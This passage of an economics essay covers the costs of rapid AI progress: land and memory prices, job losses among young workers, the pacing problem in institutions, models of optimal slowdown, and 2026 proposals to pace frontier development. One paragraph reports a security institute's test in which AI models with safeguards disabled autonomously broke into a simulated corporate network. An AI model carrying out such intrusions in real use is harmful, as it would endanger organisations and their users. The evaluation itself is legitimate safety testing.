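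AI is probably the main cause, but manufacturers had also cut investment after a glut in 2022 and 2023, and worried buyers tend to stockpile. Nobody has reliably measured how much each of these contributed. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Unlike land, memory can be produced in greater quantities once companies have built new factories, and the industry has often built too many after a shortage.

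### Land and other things in limited supply

In *Three Observations*, Altman forecasts a dramatic rise in land prices. This goes further than the island example, where the price of land rises only as fast as total income. If land prices also kept pace with total income in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, land would be 32% more expensive by 2030 than it would have been without AI.

Land prices can rise faster than incomes only if people spend a growing share of their income on land. In a standard model, if the supply of everything else doubles, land's price relative to other goods rises by a factor of 2^(1/σ), where σ measures how readily people accept other goods in place of land. The relative price doubles if σ is 1, quadruples if it is 0.5 and rises only 1.4-fold if it is 2. A family that insists on a garden near the city centre has a low σ. Video calls and self-driving cars might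 raise σ by making distant homes more practical.

The supply of useful land can grow. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in 14 rich countries in *No Price Like Home* (2017). Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly level from 1870 to the middle of the twentieth century, although incomes grew a great deal, and then rose strongly. Better transport had held prices down by bringing cheap land within reach of cities, but this effect later faded. Rising land prices account for about 80% of the increase in house prices after the Second World War. Better farming can also reduce the demand for farmland, so AI could make some land cheaper by improving transport or farming.

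Much of the scarcity of land in cities comes from legal limits on building. Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel (2021) compared the price per square metre that builders pay for land with permission for a house and the price that homeowners pay for a slightly larger garden. Without building restrictions, the two prices should be about the same. Around San Francisco, the permission added more than $400,000 to the price of a quarter-acre plot. In 2016, Auckland allowed more homes per plot on about three quarters of its residential land, and construction boomed. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that six years later, rents for family homes were more than a fifth lower than they would have been without the change.

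Data centres themselves need little land. If a large site takes four square kilometres per gigawatt of capacity and runs at 60% of capacity on average, all the data centres that the IEA expects in 2030 would cover about 720 square kilometres, less than half the area of Greater London. Developers can still outbid other buyers for land near power lines and fibre-optic cables, and communities often object to data centres.

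A few goods, such as Vermeers and the houses with the best view of a particular bay, are in fixed supply whatever the law, so their prices depend on what the richest buyers can pay. Malik (2026), in *Abundance Has a Landlord*, argues that AI makes knowledge less valuable and land more valuable, at the expense of professionals. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls so much that total wages hardly change, while income from capital rises by about 80%. If land prices rose in line with output, people who live on wages would have to spend about a third more of their income to rent the same plot. Prices at the top of the market could rise much more.

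Owners of several properties would gain the most. A family that owns only its home would be richer on paper, but if it moved, the next home would cost more too. Renters and young people would lose unless they owned shares in the companies that profit from AI. Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* proposes one remedy, a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of private land and of large companies, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. The owner of a plot worth $200,000 would pay $5,000 a year. Taxing most goods discourages people from making them, but taxing land, excluding any buildings on it, doesn't reduce the amount of land.

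## The costs that rapid change imposes on others

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision causing it. If a tenant's rent rises because AI has made other people richer, the landlord gains what the tenant loses. Rapid change can also cause losses that benefit no one. A company that replaces its accountants with AI this year, instead of over ten years, gets the savings sooner and may take customers from slower rivals. But the accountants have less time to retrain, and more of them are looking for work at once. The company doesn't pay for the extra months they spend unemployed, so it has no financial reason to slow down.

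### How fast jobs can disappear

If 10% of jobs disappear over 20 years, the economy loses 0.5% of its original jobs each year; if they disappear over four years, it loses 2.5%. Retirements can cover the slower loss but not the faster one. In *The pace of Boomer retirements has accelerated in the past year* (2020), the Pew Research Center reported that the number of retired American baby boomers had been growing by about 2 million a year since 2011. The US labour force was about 160 million, so roughly 1.25% of it retired each year. Over four years, retirements would cover only half of the lost jobs, and about 8 million people would have to find other work.

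In practice, job losses would also be concentrated in certain occupations. If they all fell on occupations that employ a fifth of workers, those occupations would shrink by 2.5% a year in the slow case and 12.5% in the fast one. Even in the slow case, jobs in those occupations would disappear faster than workers retired from them.

Losing a job costs more when many other people are losing theirs. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who had lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings over the rest of their careers, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. For someone who earned $60,000 a year, those losses come to $84,000 and $168,000. One company's layoffs can therefore make job loss more costly for workers laid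 off elsewhere, although recessions also reduce earnings in other ways.

### Young workers

When a company shrinks by not replacing people who leave, its existing staff keep their jobs, but people looking for their first job have fewer openings. The Banque de France reports signs of this in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment in the exposed occupations has not clearly fallen.

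In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar gap in the United States, where employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

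A weak economy could explain a general fall in hiring, but it doesn't so easily explain why, in France and the United States, occupations exposed to AI did worse than others. But those occupations may differ in other ways. Many of the jobs are in technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though it's unclear how many.

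Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 60,000 a year, or less than 0.04% of the labour force. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people they never hired.

### When attackers get expert skills first

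A sudden fall in the price of expert skill can also endanger people who never use AI. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. A real attack would be harder, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in.

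Attackers can use a new skill at once, while defenders may have to replace equipment and software in thousands of organisations. Suppose a company takes 60 days to install a security fix, and criminals take 45 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The company is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to five days and the company works no faster, the exposure grows to 55 days.

Cryptography is especially slow to replace because so many systems depend on it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It says the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum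 computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027, so even the discoverers, with large budgets and advance knowledge, may need months. A small hospital or water company would probably take longer, and new cryptography can't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

The project that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux showed that cheap skill helps defenders too, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. If a developer gives defenders a new model a few months before everyone else, they can fix many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.

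### Institutions that can't keep up

Laws and government procedures also take time to change, and technology often advances faster than the rules that govern it. Legal scholars call this the "pacing problem", as Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality*.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how serious the problem could become by imagining the past century at ten times the speed. In their scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

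If everything sped up equally, events would turn out the same way, only sooner. But people can't think or learn ten times as fast, so a century of change in a decade would be like living through that century at its normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed schedules would make this worse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators met on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

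MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help with many decisions, but some decisions will come up before good advisers exist. They therefore want governments to prepare now, for example by making it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have much more time. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. The last step usually takes decades, because companies must reorganise their work and regulators must be satisfied that the products are safe. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

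Slow adoption by businesses so far supports this view. The view is most convincing where an organisation has to change before AI has much effect, as in a hospital or a court. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, since criminals don't need a regulator's approval, or about AI developers, who already use their own models throughout their research. Narayanan and Kapoor would address such dangers mainly by strengthening defences, which works only if the defenders have enough time.

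Sometimes the people who bear the burdens of rapid change get a direct vote. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data-centre measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry's opponents won almost all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited air pollution, water use and electricity bills, though data centres' effect on bills has varied widely by region.

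Places that hold such votes probably have unusually strong opposition, so the results don't show what Americans in general think. Local voters also have little reason to consider the benefits to AI users elsewhere. If a town turns a data centre away, the developer may build it in the next county, where other people will have the same objections.

### When slower adoption is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out when delaying a new technology is worth the benefits lost by waiting. It models an economy that can switch to the technology one industry at a time. The technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, the harm in every industry using the technology exceeds the benefits, and half of those industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one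 will ever happen. In this model, it is therefore best to start with the industries where the harm would be smallest and add the others as confidence in the technology's safety grows.

In their example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula then gives the following results:

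| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Best share of industries using the technology, if it improves 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster a technology improves, the more slowly industries should eventually adopt it. A more powerful technology does more harm in a disaster. Rapid improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so waiting a few years gives up a smaller share of them.

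Companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the harm it causes. Suppose a disaster would cause yearly harm worth four times an industry's output, and the industry's companies would bear half of that harm. With 2.6% improvement, the ideal tax on using the technology starts at 71% of the industry's output and falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. If governments can't set a separate tax for each industry, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

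These results depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that trying the technology in a few industries might teach people more, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. The estimates of a disaster's likelihood and harm are also little more than guesses.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by waiting and by using it. A company knows at least as much as the regulator but is too eager to expand, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. They prove that an adjustable speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company can expand in each period and changes the cap as evidence comes in. The company can still go more slowly if it learns something worrying,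 and society never loses when it does, because the company is too eager to begin with. A slower pace also gives governments time to write laws and researchers time to make the technology safer.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes the economy grow 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra income, so at some point they should stop using the AI. They reach that point when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts the current ratio in the United States at about six.

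The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value:

| Value of each doubling of income | Time to use the AI | Final income compared with today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

People should accept considerably more risk from AI if it also cures diseases, because it then saves lives as well as endangering them. The main harm of delay is that people die before the cures arrive. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

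About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. A one-year delay would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than that. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

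The calculation works only if the delay lowers the risk, which depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

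### Attempts to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law to limit the speed of AI development and describes measures that his company, Anthropic, has since adopted voluntarily. The company has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the decision, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

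The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

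A waiting period might achieve more. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their results are not independent of Lifland's:

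| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than the waiting period because the period applies to every new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day waiting period produces a total delay well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

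Others want a court to halt development of the most advanced models. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. If the lawsuit succeeded, it would bind several leading competitors at once, which no company can do by slowing down alone.

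### What one developer can achieve

As Amodei points out, six weeks is a long time for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. A developer that slows down bears the whole commercial cost but shares any gain in safety with everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with three developers, each deciding how much of its computing capacity to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

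In the model, a developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard, which is the accumulated risk of catastrophe, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ is the value of a month's lead in the contest, set at 7.5%, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, set at one half. With three developers, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If all three slowed down together, none would fall behind and they would count the danger to all of them, so a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

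| What the developers do | Time until AI surpasses human scientists in every field | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the best common pace, and its rivals choose their own | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All slow down, by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the best common pace | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three would bring. The starting risk of 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment, not from data. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, which the common rule lowers to about 4%. The strength of competition is another assumption, set so that the developers race at a chosen speed, so the model can't prove that competition is what makes real companies hurry.

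On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing capacity lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the developers didn't respond by speeding up.

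Amodei thinks one company can also influence the others by example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also encourages the others to race. Anthropic could set a good example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes.

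Companies could agree on a common pace, but competition law makes some agreements between rivals risky, and outsiders may not trust the companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown.

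An American law would solve only part of the problem, because it wouldn't bind developers in China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A strict American limit could therefore gain about a year at most before Chinese developers caught up, unless export controls or other measures slowed them too.
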